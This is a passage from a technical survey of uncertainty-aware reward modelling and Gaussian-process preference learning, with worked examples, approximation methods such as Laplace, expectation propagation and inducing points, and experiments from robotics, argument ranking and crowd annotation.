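Their evidence that the variance is useful in practice is stronger. On 2,000 prompts from a held-out validation set, accuracy was higher among predictions with low uncertainty. The most telling experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses. The policy generated several responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and URM ranked them, although it had not been trained for that policy's outputs. Training on all the resulting pairs could make the policy worse, but with GPT-4 as judge, training on the half with the lowest uncertainty produced a better policy than training with a reward model matched to the policy. A policy trained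 with PPO without any penalty beat its starting point in 60.2 per cent of comparisons, and penalizing responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold raised that figure at all three thresholds tested.

Lou and colleagues attribute these gains to the removal of unfamiliar responses. The gains could also come from removing ambiguous responses, which would have large variances too, since dropping pairs that people find hard to rank should improve the training data for any policy. The gains are real under either explanation, but only the first would make a variance head a defence against overoptimization. Under the second, the search would find overrated responses with a low predicted variance as readily as the rest.

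## The Gaussian-process preference model of Chu and Ghahramani

*Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) estimates how uncertain each item's reward remains given the comparisons collected so far, whereas a variance head learns how much people's judgments vary. The model keeps the equal, independent noise of Thurstone's Case V and adds a probability distribution over the whole reward function. Updating that distribution on comparisons gives every item, including those nobody has compared, a best estimate of its reward and an epistemic uncertainty. The items were things like computer processors, abalones and medical abstracts, so the model was small enough to write out in full.

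### A distribution over reward functions

Describe each item x by a list of numbers, its features, and write f(x) for its latent reward. A Gaussian process treats the function f as random, and the rewards at any finite set of items are jointly normal. Two choices define it. The mean is the expected reward before any comparisons, which Chu and Ghahramani set to zero everywhere. The kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance between the rewards of two items. Their main choice was the Gaussian kernel:

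K(x, x′) = exp(−(κ/2) × squared distance between x and x′).

With κ = 1, the covariance is 1 at distance zero, 0.61 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.01 at distance 3. Evidence about one item therefore affects estimates for nearby items but has little effect on an item three units away. A larger κ makes the covariance fall faster with distance and allows the reward to change more abruptly. A second version of the kernel has a separate κ for each feature, and a feature with a κ near zero has almost no effect.

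The kernel encodes the model's main assumption, that similar items have similar rewards. If a correct answer and a subtly wrong one have similar features, their rewards will be nearly the same under the prior.

For a comparison between items v and u, the likelihood is

P(v preferred to u) = Φ( (f(v) − f(u)) / (√2σ) ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each item. Comparisons determine only the size of the rewards relative to the noise. Chu and Ghahramani fixed the prior variance of every reward at 1, since K(x, x) = 1, and left σ free. Because every item shares the same σ, the model avoids the worst of the scale problem that troubles a variance head.

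### The search for the peak

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior density times the likelihood of every comparison. The prior is normal, but multiplying it by factors of Φ gives a distribution that isn't, and its normalizing constant has no convenient formula. Chu and Ghahramani therefore look first for its peak, the set of rewards that minimizes

S(f) = −Σₖ ln Φ(zₖ) + ½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f.

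Here f is the vector of rewards at the n distinct items, and zₖ is the winner's reward minus the loser's in the k-th comparison, divided by √2σ. In the second term, Σ is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the items. The first term is the ordinary training loss of a reward model, with normal noise in place of logistic noise. The second term penalizes large rewards and large differences in reward between nearby items.

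Both terms are convex, so S has no false minima, and Newton's method finds the bottom. The result doesn't depend on a random starting point, as it does for a neural network. At the peak the rewards satisfy

f = Σβ,

where βᵢ adds up the pulls on item i from all its comparisons. Each comparison pulls the winner up and the loser down by φ(z)/Φ(z), divided by √2σ, where φ is the standard normal density. An upset produces a large pull: φ(z)/Φ(z) is 2.37 if the winner's estimated reward was lower by two units of √2σ, 0.80 if the estimates were equal and 0.06 if the winner was ahead by two units. The estimated reward of a new item x is the sum of βᵢK(x, xᵢ) over the compared items.

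### The spread around the peak

The Laplace approximation replaces S by a parabola that touches it at the minimum. The slope there is zero, so the Taylor expansion to second order has no linear term:

S(f) ≈ S(f̂) + ½ (f − f̂)ᵀ(Σ⁻¹ + Λ)(f − f̂),

with f̂ for the peak. The posterior density is proportional to e^(−S), and the exponential of an upside-down parabola is a normal density. Its mean is f̂ and its covariance matrix is (Σ⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹. The matrix Σ⁻¹ is the precision that the prior supplies, and Λ, the curvature of the training loss, is the precision that the comparisons add.

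One comparison adds h(h + z)/(2σ²) to the precision of its own reward gap, where h = φ(z)/Φ(z). In units where √2σ = 1, this is 0.64 for two items with equal estimates, 0.11 for a gap of 2 and 0.01 for a gap of 3, so a comparison between very unequal items barely narrows the posterior when it goes as expected.

For a new pair r and s, write μ for the posterior mean of a reward, V for its variance and C(r, s) for the covariance between the two. Then

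P(r preferred to s) = Φ( (μ(r) − μ(s)) / √(2σ² + V(r) + V(s) − 2C(r, s)) ).

The term 2σ² is the aleatoric part, and the other three terms together give the epistemic variance of the reward gap. A large epistemic variance moves the prediction towards 50 per cent without changing which item is favoured.

### One comparison worked through

In an example with κ = 1 and √2σ = 1, two items have a single feature, with values 0 and 1. Item 0 wins the only comparison.

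Before the comparison each reward has variance 1, and the covariance between them is e^(−1/2) = 0.607. The gap between the rewards therefore has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.787. At the peak, the gap d solves

d = 0.787 × φ(d)/Φ(d),

which gives d = 0.43, with item 0 at about 0.21 and item 1 at about −0.21. The comparison adds a precision of 0.533 to the prior precision of 1/0.787 = 1.271, so the variance of the gap falls to 1/1.804 = 0.55. If the two items met again, the predicted chance that item 0 would win is

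Φ(0.43/√(1 + 0.55)) = 63.5 per cent.

Computing the posterior exactly, instead of using the Laplace approximation, gives a prediction of 64.5 per cent. A Bradley–Terry model trained to convergence on this one comparison without regularisation would push the gap towards infinity and the prediction towards 100 per cent.

The comparison also changes the estimates for items that were not compared. The estimated reward at any position x is 0.546 × (K(x, 0) − K(x, 1)), which peaks at 0.31 at x = −0.55, beyond the winner at x = 0. If 0 is better than 1, a smooth reward function probably keeps rising a little past 0. An optimizer that looked only for the highest estimate would therefore choose an untested item. Farther out, the estimate soon returns toward the prior mean because the kernel is Gaussian, and by x = −3 it is down to 0.006. With a linear kernel, in which K(x, x′) is the sum of the products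 of the features, the estimate would keep rising linearly as x decreased.

### Uncertainty about a reward and about a comparison

Items at 10 and 20 are far from the data and from each other. Each has an estimated reward of zero and a variance of 1, the same as before any comparisons, and the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred to the other. Items at 10 and 10.1 are also far from the data, but their kernel value is 0.995, so their rewards must be nearly equal, even though both are uncertain.

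| Pair | Variance of each reward | Variance of the gap | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1, compared once | 0.94 | 0.55 | 63.5% |
| 10 and 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 10 and 10.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 50% |

The variance of a reward is different from the variance of the difference between two rewards, and a single number for each response can't represent both. A predicted preference of 50 per cent means that either item could be much better if their inputs are 10 and 20, but that the two are almost certainly close to a tie if their inputs are 10 and 10.1.

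One comparison between items 0 and 1 cut the variance of the gap between their rewards by 30 per cent, but the variance of each reward by only 6 per cent. Even a million such comparisons would not bring the variance of either reward below 0.80, because they give no information about the level that the two rewards share.

In best-of-n sampling, all the candidates answer the same prompt, so only the gaps between their rewards affect which one is chosen. A penalty based on each response's own variance also includes uncertainty about the level they share. It may therefore mark a prompt as high-risk when only that shared level is uncertain and the best response is clear. Estimating the uncertainty in the gaps requires the covariances between rewards, which a reward model that outputs only one mean and one variance per response does not provide.

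### Choosing the kernel settings by evidence

The settings κ and σ have to come from somewhere. Chu and Ghahramani choose the values with the highest evidence, which is the probability that the model assigned to the observed comparisons before seeing any of them, averaged over all the reward functions in the prior. The Laplace approximation gives a formula for it:

P(comparisons) ≈ e^(−S(f̂)) × |I + ΣΛ|^(−1/2).

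The first factor is larger when the reward function at the peak is plausible and fits the data well. In the second factor, the bars denote a determinant and I is the identity matrix. This factor is smaller when the prior is flexible and the data have narrowed it a great deal.

A single comparison can't help to choose a kernel, because by symmetry every kernel gives item 0 a 50 per cent chance of beating item 1 in advance. The Laplace formula comes close, at 49.7 per cent. Suppose that an item at 0.1 also beats an item at 1.1. With κ = 1 the two pairs are near neighbours, and the joint probability of the two results is 0.32. With a very large κ the pairs are effectively independent, and the probability is 0.25. The evidence therefore favours the smoother kernel. If the item at 1.1 had won instead, the probabilities would have been 0.18 and 0.25, which would favour the rougher kernel.

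The formula has gradients in ln κ and ln σ, so an optimizer can adjust many settings at once without a validation set. Chu and Ghahramani suggest trying several starting points because the evidence, unlike S, can have more than one peak. A full Bayesian treatment would also average over κ and σ, but they judged that the sampling would take too much computation. Using a single value for each setting ignores uncertainty about the settings, which can be considerable when there are few comparisons.

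### The 2005 experiments

Chu and Ghahramani took five datasets in which every item has a known numerical value, such as the price of a house, and used the values to decide the winner of each comparison. They trained on 100 to 1,000 random pairs, tested on 20,000 others and repeated this 20 times. The baseline was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. They trained it on two labelled examples per comparison. The table gives the average percentage of wrong predictions.

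| Dataset | Training pairs | Features | Support vector machine | Gaussian process, one κ | Gaussian process, a κ per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 100 | 27 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 16.6 |
| Triazines | 300 | 60 | 20.4 | 17.8 | 18.3 |
| Machine CPU | 500 | 6 | 15.3 | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| Boston housing | 700 | 13 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| Abalone | 1,000 | 10 | 18.8 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

The Gaussian process with a single κ made fewer errors on all five datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on Triazines, Machine CPU and Abalone. Using a separate κ for each feature reduced errors considerably on Boston housing but did slightly worse elsewhere. Some loss of accuracy on Pyrimidines is unsurprising, because the method had to use the evidence from 100 comparisons to set 27 values of κ.

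These results support the posterior means but do not test the variances. The denominator in the prediction formula is always positive, so the predicted winner is the item with the higher mean, and the error rates would have been the same with variances ten times too large. The comparisons were also free of noise and contradictions, since each one followed from a fixed number. Testing the uncertainty would have required the predicted probabilities, but Chu and Ghahramani report only error rates.

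Chu and Ghahramani compared the running times of the Gaussian process and a support vector machine on OHSUMED, a collection of medical abstracts that experts had graded as definitely, possibly or not relevant to a query. One query had 201 graded documents, each described by 576 word weights. They trained on 100 to 1,000 pairs of documents with different grades, this time with a linear kernel. The two methods were about equally accurate. The support vector machine's running time grew roughly as the number of pairs to the power 2.2, so ten times as many pairs took about 160 times as long. The Gaussian process took almost the same time for all the numbers of pairs tested.

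The difference arises because the Gaussian process works with a matrix whose size is the number of distinct items, and 1,000 pairs drawn from 201 documents involve only 201 items. The computation grows with the cube of that number. Preference data for language models rarely have so few items relative to comparisons. If every response appears in just one comparison, there are twice as many items as comparisons, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of comparisons.

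### Comparisons as a classification problem

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, simplified the model by working with the gap directly. Let g(u, v) = f(u) − f(v). The likelihood depends only on g, and predicting whether u beats v is then an ordinary two-class problem whose input is the pair. A difference of jointly normal variables is normal, so a Gaussian process on f implies one on g. Multiplying out the covariance of f(u) − f(v) with f(u′) − f(v′) gives its kernel:

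K_pref((u, v), (u′, v′)) = K(u, u′) + K(v, v′) − K(u, v′) − K(v, u′).

This preference kernel measures how much knowing the result of one comparison helps predict another. In the example above, the pair (0, 1) has a kernel value of 0.787 with itself, 0.777 with the pair (0.1, 1.1) and almost zero with (10, 11). Swapping the two items of a pair flips the sign of the kernel value, which guarantees that the probabilities of "u beats v" and "v beats u" add up to 1. The reformulation doesn't change the predictions, but it allows any method or program for Gaussian-process classification to be used for preferences.

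Chu and Ghahramani had suggested choosing comparisons by their expected information and left it for future work. Houlsby and colleagues turned the idea into a rule they called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). For a candidate comparison with outcome y, the rule computes

expected information = H(y) − average of H(y given f),

where H is entropy in bits, equal to 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now. The second is how unpredictable it would remain to someone who knew the reward function, averaged over the posterior. Their difference is the epistemic part.

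Earlier methods computed the same quantity from the other end, as the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward function. That required a new posterior for every candidate question and every possible answer. Because information between two variables is symmetric, Houlsby and colleagues could compute it from the answers instead, with a single posterior. If the gap has posterior mean m and variance V, and √2σ = 1, their approximation is

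H(Φ(m/√(V + 1))) − c × exp(−m²/(2(V + c²)))/√(V + c²), with c = √(π ln 2/2) ≈ 1.04,

where H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p.

For the three pairs in the example, the formula gives 0.41 bits for comparing 10 with 20, 0.18 bits for comparing 0 with 1 again, and 0.005 bits for comparing 10 with 10.1. The first comparison is about 90 times as informative as the last, although the model predicts 50 per cent for both.

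Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD on classification problems and on three preference datasets that they built in the same way as Chu and Ghahramani's. BALD was among the best of the methods they compared on every dataset and needed fewer labels than random choice. A rule that chose the least predictable case did badly on an artificial classification problem with a cluster of noisy points. It did as well as BALD on many of the real datasets, which Houlsby and colleagues took as a sign that those data contained little noise. The preference datasets had no noise by construction, so the experiments give little evidence of how much BALD would help with human annotators, who often disagree. The kernel settings stayed fixed throughout, and BALD sometimes chose poor questions at the start. To avoid this, Houlsby and colleagues suggest choosing the first few questions at random and then tuning the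 settings.

### What the Laplace approximation distorts

After item 0 beats item 1, their utility gap (item 0 minus item 1) could plausibly be large and positive, but not large and negative. The true posterior over the gap is therefore skewed, with a long tail on the positive side. The Laplace approximation is symmetric and centered on the posterior's peak, which the prior keeps near zero, so it puts too much probability on negative gaps and too little in the positive tail.

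Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, explain why this gets worse with many items. Most of the mass of a high-dimensional normal distribution lies in a thin shell far from its centre. The observed labels cut away the parts of the shell that contradict them, which leaves the remaining mass well away from the origin but hardly moves the peak. An approximation centred on the peak therefore makes the rewards too small and the predictions too cautious.

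Expectation propagation also fits a normal distribution, but it approximates the posterior's mean and variance instead of locating its peak. It first replaces each likelihood factor with a normal curve. Then, for one factor at a time, it restores the exact factor, computes the resulting mean and variance of the reward concerned, and adjusts that factor's curve to reproduce them. It cycles through the data until the curves stop changing.

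With a single comparison, expectation propagation gives the exact mean and variance. The next table shows items 0 and 1 again, first with the original prior and then with one that gives the rewards a standard deviation of 5.

| | Laplace | Expectation propagation | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1: centre of the gap | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Standard deviation 1: predicted preference | 63.5% | 64.6% | 64.5% |
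| Standard deviation 5: centre of the gap | 1.75 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| Standard deviation 5: predicted preference | 77.0% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The choice of method hardly matters when the rewards vary little compared with the noise, but the Laplace prediction is 13 points too low when they vary a lot. Kuss and Rasmussen found the same pattern on real data, where the two methods agreed for small prior variances and diverged for large ones. For one case in a task of distinguishing handwritten threes from fives, the Laplace approximation put the probability of one class at 18 per cent, while expectation propagation put it below 0.1 per cent. A long sampling run, which approaches the exact posterior, agreed with expectation propagation.

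Accuracy figures don't show most of this, because the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation usually agree on the sign of the reward gap. On a dataset of crabs, both misclassified 2.0 per cent of cases, but the predictions carried 0.68 bits of information per case with the Laplace approximation and 0.91 with expectation propagation. Chu and Ghahramani's error rates may therefore be reliable even if the underlying probabilities were inaccurate.

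An overly cautious approximation overstates uncertainty by different amounts in different cases, so it can change which cases look most uncertain. Houlsby and colleagues measured this effect on a cancer classification dataset. They chose a question by the BALD rule under each approximation and compared its true information with that of the best available question. Expectation propagation lost 7.5 per cent of the attainable information, and the Laplace approximation lost 41.6 per cent. Their closed formula for the second entropy term caused almost none of the loss.

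The two methods took similar amounts of time in Kuss and Rasmussen's implementation. *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008), a broader comparison, recommends expectation propagation almost always, unless computing time is very limited.

*Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) introduced an exact alternative for preferences with normal noise. It proved that the posterior of the 2005 model belongs to a known family, the skew Gaussian processes, which extend the normal distribution to lopsided shapes. A program can draw samples from this posterior, though the computation still grows with the cube of the amount of data. In searches for the best item through a sequence of comparisons, the method found good items faster and with less computation than the Laplace approximation. *A unified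 framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020), by the same three researchers, extended the method to mixtures of ratings and comparisons, where it also outperformed expectation propagation. The posterior has no such closed form under the logistic noise of Bradley–Terry.

### People without one consistent utility

The 2005 model assumes that all comparisons reflect a single reward function, with fresh noise added in each comparison. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) keeps the Gaussian-process prior but changes the likelihood to suit other ways people choose. Its running example is a person comparing room temperatures.

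One change concerns noise that is shared by all comparisons involving an item. Suppose a draught makes 18 degrees feel colder than it is. Every comparison involving 18 degrees then has the same error, but the 2005 likelihood treats these comparisons as independent evidence. In a simulation with 80 comparisons among 16 temperatures, the 2005 likelihood fitted the noise as if it were part of Alice's taste and understated the uncertainty. A likelihood with one shared error per temperature avoided both faults. The two likelihoods are equivalent if each item appears in only one comparison. The difference could matter for reward models when an annotator ranks four responses and the developer converts the ranking into six pairs, because misreading one response affects three of the pairs.

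Another change, based on a 1956 proposal by the psychologist Duncan Luce, lets people decline to choose. Alice prefers one temperature only if its utility exceeds the other's by more than a threshold, the just noticeable difference. Otherwise, she reports that she can't tell them apart. Such a report is informative because it limits the difference in utility to a narrow band around zero, whereas a forced choice between the same two temperatures would be close to a coin toss.

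Under a third likelihood, Alice has several utilities, such as one for exercising and one for relaxing. She prefers a temperature only if it is better on every utility, and otherwise reports a conflict. With two utilities and noise, the probability that she prefers a given temperature is the product of two Φ terms, one for each utility. If a temperature is ahead by one unit of noise on both utilities, Alice prefers it with probability 0.71 and reports a conflict with probability 0.27. If it is ahead by one unit on one utility and behind by one on the other, she reports a conflict with probability 0.73. A single-utility model would treat this second case as a near-tie, just as it would treat two almost identical temperatures. Distinguishing a conflict from a near-tie requires data in which people can report conflicts, which the usual choice between two responses doesn't allow.

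Different people can also have different reward functions. In *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues combine the preference kernel with a method that finds a few shared patterns of taste, so that one user's comparisons help predict another's.

The most radical variant drops the reward function. Alice might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of rewards can reproduce such a cycle. The preference kernel rules cycles out, because g(A, C) always equals g(A, B) + g(B, C). A different kernel,

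K(u, u′)K(v, v′) − K(u, v′)K(v, u′),

keeps only the requirement that swapping two items reverses the preference. The result is a pairwise preference model, which can predict any single comparison but has no scores to hand to an optimizer, and best-of-n sampling may find that every candidate loses to some other. Benavoli advises against using it by default, on the grounds that modelling the cause of an apparent inconsistency, whether noise, a limit of perception or conflicting aims, is more accurate and more informative than assuming that the person is irrational.

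## Scaling Gaussian-process preference models to robots and text

Chu and Ghahramani's experiments used at most 1,000 comparisons, between items with at most a few hundred features. A reward model for a language model may learn from millions of comparisons between texts. Between 2012 and 2020, three groups extended the Gaussian-process model to robot movements, perceptual experiments and written arguments. Their approximations removed most of the computation. The model still needs features that place items of similar quality close together, and such features are hard to find for text.

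### Learning a robot's reward from fifteen comparisons

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used the model to learn what a person wants a robot to do. The person watches two complete movements, called trajectories, and picks the better one. A few numbers, called features, describe each trajectory, and a Gaussian process with the Laplace approximation models the reward as a function of them. Most earlier methods for choosing which trajectories to compare assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the features, which can favour high or low speed but never a moderate one.

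Comparisons can't determine a constant added to every reward, so Bıyık and colleagues set the reward of one arbitrary reference trajectory to zero and adjusted the kernel to match. This slightly changes the prior, although they argue that it adds no assumption. With the Gaussian kernel at κ = 1, the adjustment lowers the variance of the difference in reward between the reference and a trajectory one unit away from 0.787 to 0.632.

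The program computes the expected information gain, the quantity used in BALD, for every pair in a set of random trajectories and asks about the pair with the highest value. Comparing a trajectory with itself always scores zero. An older rule, designed to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible, could select this useless comparison.

In simulations, artificial users answered up to 200 questions about a car and about a robot that hits a falling capsule into a basket. Four features described the car and two described the robot. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process learned it better than a linear model did. The linear model learned linear rewards faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. Choosing questions by expected information beat choosing them at random. The test trajectories were deliberately diverse, and Bıyık and colleagues warn that the advantage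 could vanish on a test set that, like the training set, contained mostly uneventful trajectories.

In the user study, ten people taught a robot arm to play a form of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person had privately assigned scores to the targets. The robot controlled only the speed and angle of its shot and had no information about the targets' locations. Each method learned from 15 comparisons, and then the robot played the shot with the highest learned reward.

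| Method | Accuracy on new comparisons | Average rating of the best shot, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, informative questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, informative questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The accuracy figures come from 50 test questions, five per person, so the gap between 74 and 62 per cent is six answers. The ratings differ more clearly. The task favoured the Gaussian process, because a linear reward is always highest at the edge of the robot's range and some targets were in the middle. The best shots from the two methods with 62 per cent accuracy also differed considerably in quality, so accuracy on random comparisons can be a poor guide to the results of maximizing the reward. The uncertainty estimate helped choose only the questions, not the shot.

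### The cost of the exact model

Fifteen comparisons involve at most 30 trajectories, so the kernel matrix has at most 900 entries. A language-model dataset of 62,000 comparisons involves 124,000 responses if each response appears only once. Its matrix has 15.4 billion entries and takes up 123 gigabytes in double precision (8 bytes per entry). Factorizing the matrix, the slowest step, takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations for n responses, or about a minute on a processor that performs 10 trillion operations a second. The search for the posterior's peak repeats this step several times for each setting of the kernel, but memory is the first obstacle at this size.

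With 26 million comparisons and 52 million responses, the matrix would take up 22 petabytes, and the same processor would need about 150 years to factorize it once. The matrix for Houlsby and colleagues' preference kernel has one row per comparison instead of one per response, so when no response repeats, it takes up a quarter of the memory, which is still 5.4 petabytes.

### Inducing points

Benavoli recommends inducing points as a well-established remedy. These are M positions in the feature space, with M much smaller than the number of items N, and the rewards at these positions summarize the whole reward function. Snelson and Ghahramani, in *Sparse Gaussian Processes using Pseudo-inputs*, introduced a version that learns the positions together with the kernel settings. Write u for the rewards at the inducing points, K_M for the matrix of kernel values between them, and k(x) for the vector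 of kernel values between an item x and each of them. Given u, the reward of x has

mean k(x)ᵀK_M⁻¹u and variance K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK_M⁻¹k(x).

The variance is the part of the prior variance that the inducing points do not explain. With κ = 1 and a single inducing point at 0, it is 0.22 for an item at 0.5 and almost exactly 1 for an item at 3. An item far from every inducing point therefore keeps almost all of its prior uncertainty.

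Treating the unexplained parts of different items as independent reduces the computation. The large kernel matrix becomes the sum of a rank-M matrix and a diagonal one, so the computation grows as NM² instead of N³. With 124,000 responses (N) and 500 inducing points (M), that is a reduction by a factor of about 60,000. Computing the variance of a new reward takes on the order of M² operations instead of N², which matters for reinforcement learning because the reward model has to score every response the policy produces.

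The independence assumption can make active learning waste questions on near-duplicates. In the earlier example, the gap between the rewards at 10 and 10.1 has a variance of 0.01 under the exact model. If every inducing point is far away, the approximation treats the two rewards as independent. The variance of the gap then rises to 2, and the expected information from comparing the two items rises from 0.005 to 0.41 bits.

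Nielsen, Jensen and Larsen (2012), in *Pseudo Inputs for Pairwise Learning with Gaussian Processes*, derived a version of the approximation for the pairwise likelihood. They related it to two standard families, one that drops all the unexplained correlations and one that keeps them within groups of items. They demonstrated it on one toy problem and two real datasets, and presented both gains and pitfalls. The work came from research on tuning hearing aids, where a Gaussian process learned which settings a user prefers. Nielsen (2015), in *Systems for Personalization of Hearing Instruments*, reports that the system found a significantly preferred setting within ten to twenty iterations when there were up to four adjustable parameters.

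### Learning from small batches of comparisons

Even with inducing points, each update goes through all N items, so computation and memory still grow with the data. With 52 million responses and 500 inducing points, the kernel values between the two sets occupy 208 gigabytes. Simpson and Gurevych (2018) avoided this in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* by using stochastic variational inference, which updates the model from small random batches.

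The method approximates the posterior over the rewards at the inducing points by a normal distribution with covariance matrix S. It looks for the normal distribution with the largest value of

(expected log-likelihood, summed over the comparisons) − KL(approximation ‖ prior).

The sum has one term per comparison, so a random batch is enough to estimate it. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of comparisons, for example 200.
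2. Replace the curve Φ by a straight line around the current estimates, so that a normal prior leads to a normal posterior.
3. Compute the precision that the posterior would have if the whole dataset resembled the batch. This is the prior precision plus the precision from the batch, multiplied by the number of comparisons in the dataset and divided by the number in the batch.
4. Set the new S⁻¹ to (1 − ρ) times the old one plus ρ times the precision from step 3, and update the mean in a similar way. The step size ρ shrinks from round to round.

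With 16,398 comparisons and batches of 200, each comparison in a batch has a weight of 82. Between rounds the program stores only quantities for the inducing points, so memory use doesn't grow with the dataset. The prediction formula keeps the full prior covariance between two new items, so it still treats the rewards at 10 and 10.1 as nearly equal.

The next table compares the memory that the main matrices need in double precision. The last row covers a Bayesian linear layer, which puts a probability distribution over the weights that turn a language model's internal features into a reward. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) gives 4,096 hidden units per layer for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

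| Method | 62,000 comparisons | 26 million comparisons | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, one row per response | 123 GB | 22 PB | Storing and factorizing the kernel matrix |
| Exact, one row per comparison | 31 GB | 5.4 PB | Storing and factorizing the kernel matrix |
| 500 inducing points, all data at once | 0.5 GB | 208 GB | Processing every response in each update |
| 500 inducing points, batches of 200 | 6 MB | 6 MB | The number of inducing points |
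| Bayesian linear layer, 4,096 features | 134 MB | 134 MB | The number of features |

The linear layer is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, so it avoids the large matrix without approximating the kernel. Layers that approximate a Gaussian kernel with a fixed set of random features avoid the large matrix too, because the size of their matrix also depends only on the number of features.

### Ranking arguments by how convincing they are

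Simpson and Gurevych tested their method on 1,052 arguments from online debates on 16 topics. Crowd workers had chosen the more convincing argument from each of many pairs. The clean dataset has 11,642 pairs on which the crowd's verdict was clear. The noisy dataset has 16,927 pairs, each with a single worker's answer, including 3,698 on which the worker was undecided. The Gaussian process can learn from undecided answers, which reduce its confidence. In each test, the models learned from all the arguments except those on one side of one topic, then predicted preferences between the excluded arguments.

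The inputs were 32,010 linguistic features, such as word counts and readability measures, and the 300-dimensional average of the argument's word vectors. In the next table, log loss is the average of −log(predicted probability of the observed choice), so lower is better.

| Model | Clean data: accuracy | Clean data: log loss | Noisy data: accuracy | Noisy data: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 79% | 0.47 | 70% | 0.58 |
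| Recurrent neural network | 77% | 0.57 | 73% | 0.55 |
| Gaussian process on rewards | 79% | 0.47 | 77% | 0.50 |
| Gaussian process on pairs | 81% | 0.43 | 73% | 0.53 |

The Gaussian process on pairs did best on the clean data, but the reward model, which gives each argument its own reward, was more accurate on the noisy data. Simpson and Gurevych attribute the reward model's advantage on noisy data to the preference likelihood, which can reconcile contradictory labels by treating some as errors. Tuning a separate length-scale for every feature raised the reward model's accuracy on the clean data from 79 to 80 per cent, but worsened the log loss from 0.47 to 0.51 and increased the time per test from ten minutes to about two hours.

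In an active-learning simulation, each model repeatedly received labels for the two pairs it predicted with the least certainty. The Gaussian process reached 70 per cent accuracy after 100 labels, while the support vector machine and the neural network were still below 70 per cent after 400. The Gaussian process may have selected more useful pairs, or it may only learn more from a small dataset. Repeating the simulation with randomly chosen pairs would distinguish between these explanations.

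The evidence that the model's uncertainty identifies its errors is weaker. Simpson and Gurevych report an average entropy of 0.129 for the model's correct predictions and 2.443 for its wrong ones, compared with 0.188 and 1.583 for the support vector machine. The figures for wrong predictions can't be entropies, because the entropy of a two-way prediction is at most 1 bit. They are probably log losses, which are high for every error by definition and rise with confidence in the wrong answer. If so, the Gaussian process was more overconfident in its mistakes than the support vector machine.

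Training time hardly grew as Simpson and Gurevych added arguments and comparisons, which clearly shows that the method scales in runtime. It is less clear whether a few hundred inducing points can summarize a much larger collection of texts. The main experiments used 500 inducing points for 1,052 arguments, about one for every two texts, and an exact kernel matrix for all the arguments would have taken up only 9 megabytes. With 52 million responses, each of 500 inducing points would have to represent about 100,000 responses.

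### Differences between annotators

A follow-up by Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, gives each annotator a separate reward function. The reward of item x for annotator j is

f(x, j) = t(x) + w₁(j)·v₁(x) + … + w_C(j)·v_C(x).

Here t is the consensus among all annotators. Each v is a pattern of taste, such as a preference for long answers, and each w is how strongly the annotator follows it. All these functions have Gaussian-process priors, which shrink the patterns that the data don't support.

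Suppose two answers have equal consensus rewards, but the longer one scores higher on a single pattern by one standard deviation of the noise. An annotator whose weight on that pattern is 1 prefers the longer answer with probability 84 per cent, and one whose weight is −1 prefers it with probability 16 per cent. A model that pooled their choices would predict 50 per cent and treat the answers as nearly tied. Giving each annotator separate weights addresses the split groups that worried Thurstone, if the dataset records who made each choice.

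On a dataset of 5,000 people's preferences among 100 kinds of sushi, with ten training comparisons per person, the crowd model predicted individual choices with 76 per cent accuracy. A single pooled reward function reached 65 per cent, and a separate Gaussian process for each person reached 75 per cent. The gains were smaller on the noisy argument data from 1,442 workers. Modelling the annotators raised accuracy from 77 to 79 per cent for the consensus and from 71 to 72 per cent for individual workers, but log loss, which scores the predicted probabilities, worsened slightly, from 0.51 to 0.52 and from 0.56 to 0.58 respectively.

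*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) personalizes language models with a similar weighted sum of shared patterns. It keeps one variance for a user's weights and another for the reward gap between two responses given those weights.

### Uncertainty depends on the features

Better algebra can bring the computation closer to the exact posterior, but the quality of that posterior depends on the kernel, which in turn depends on the features. For example, if text is represented by averaged word vectors, "the landlord owes the tenant" and "the tenant owes the landlord" have identical features because they contain the same words. The model must therefore give them equal rewards, with exactly zero variance in the difference, however many comparisons it is trained on and even if one sentence is right and the other wrong.

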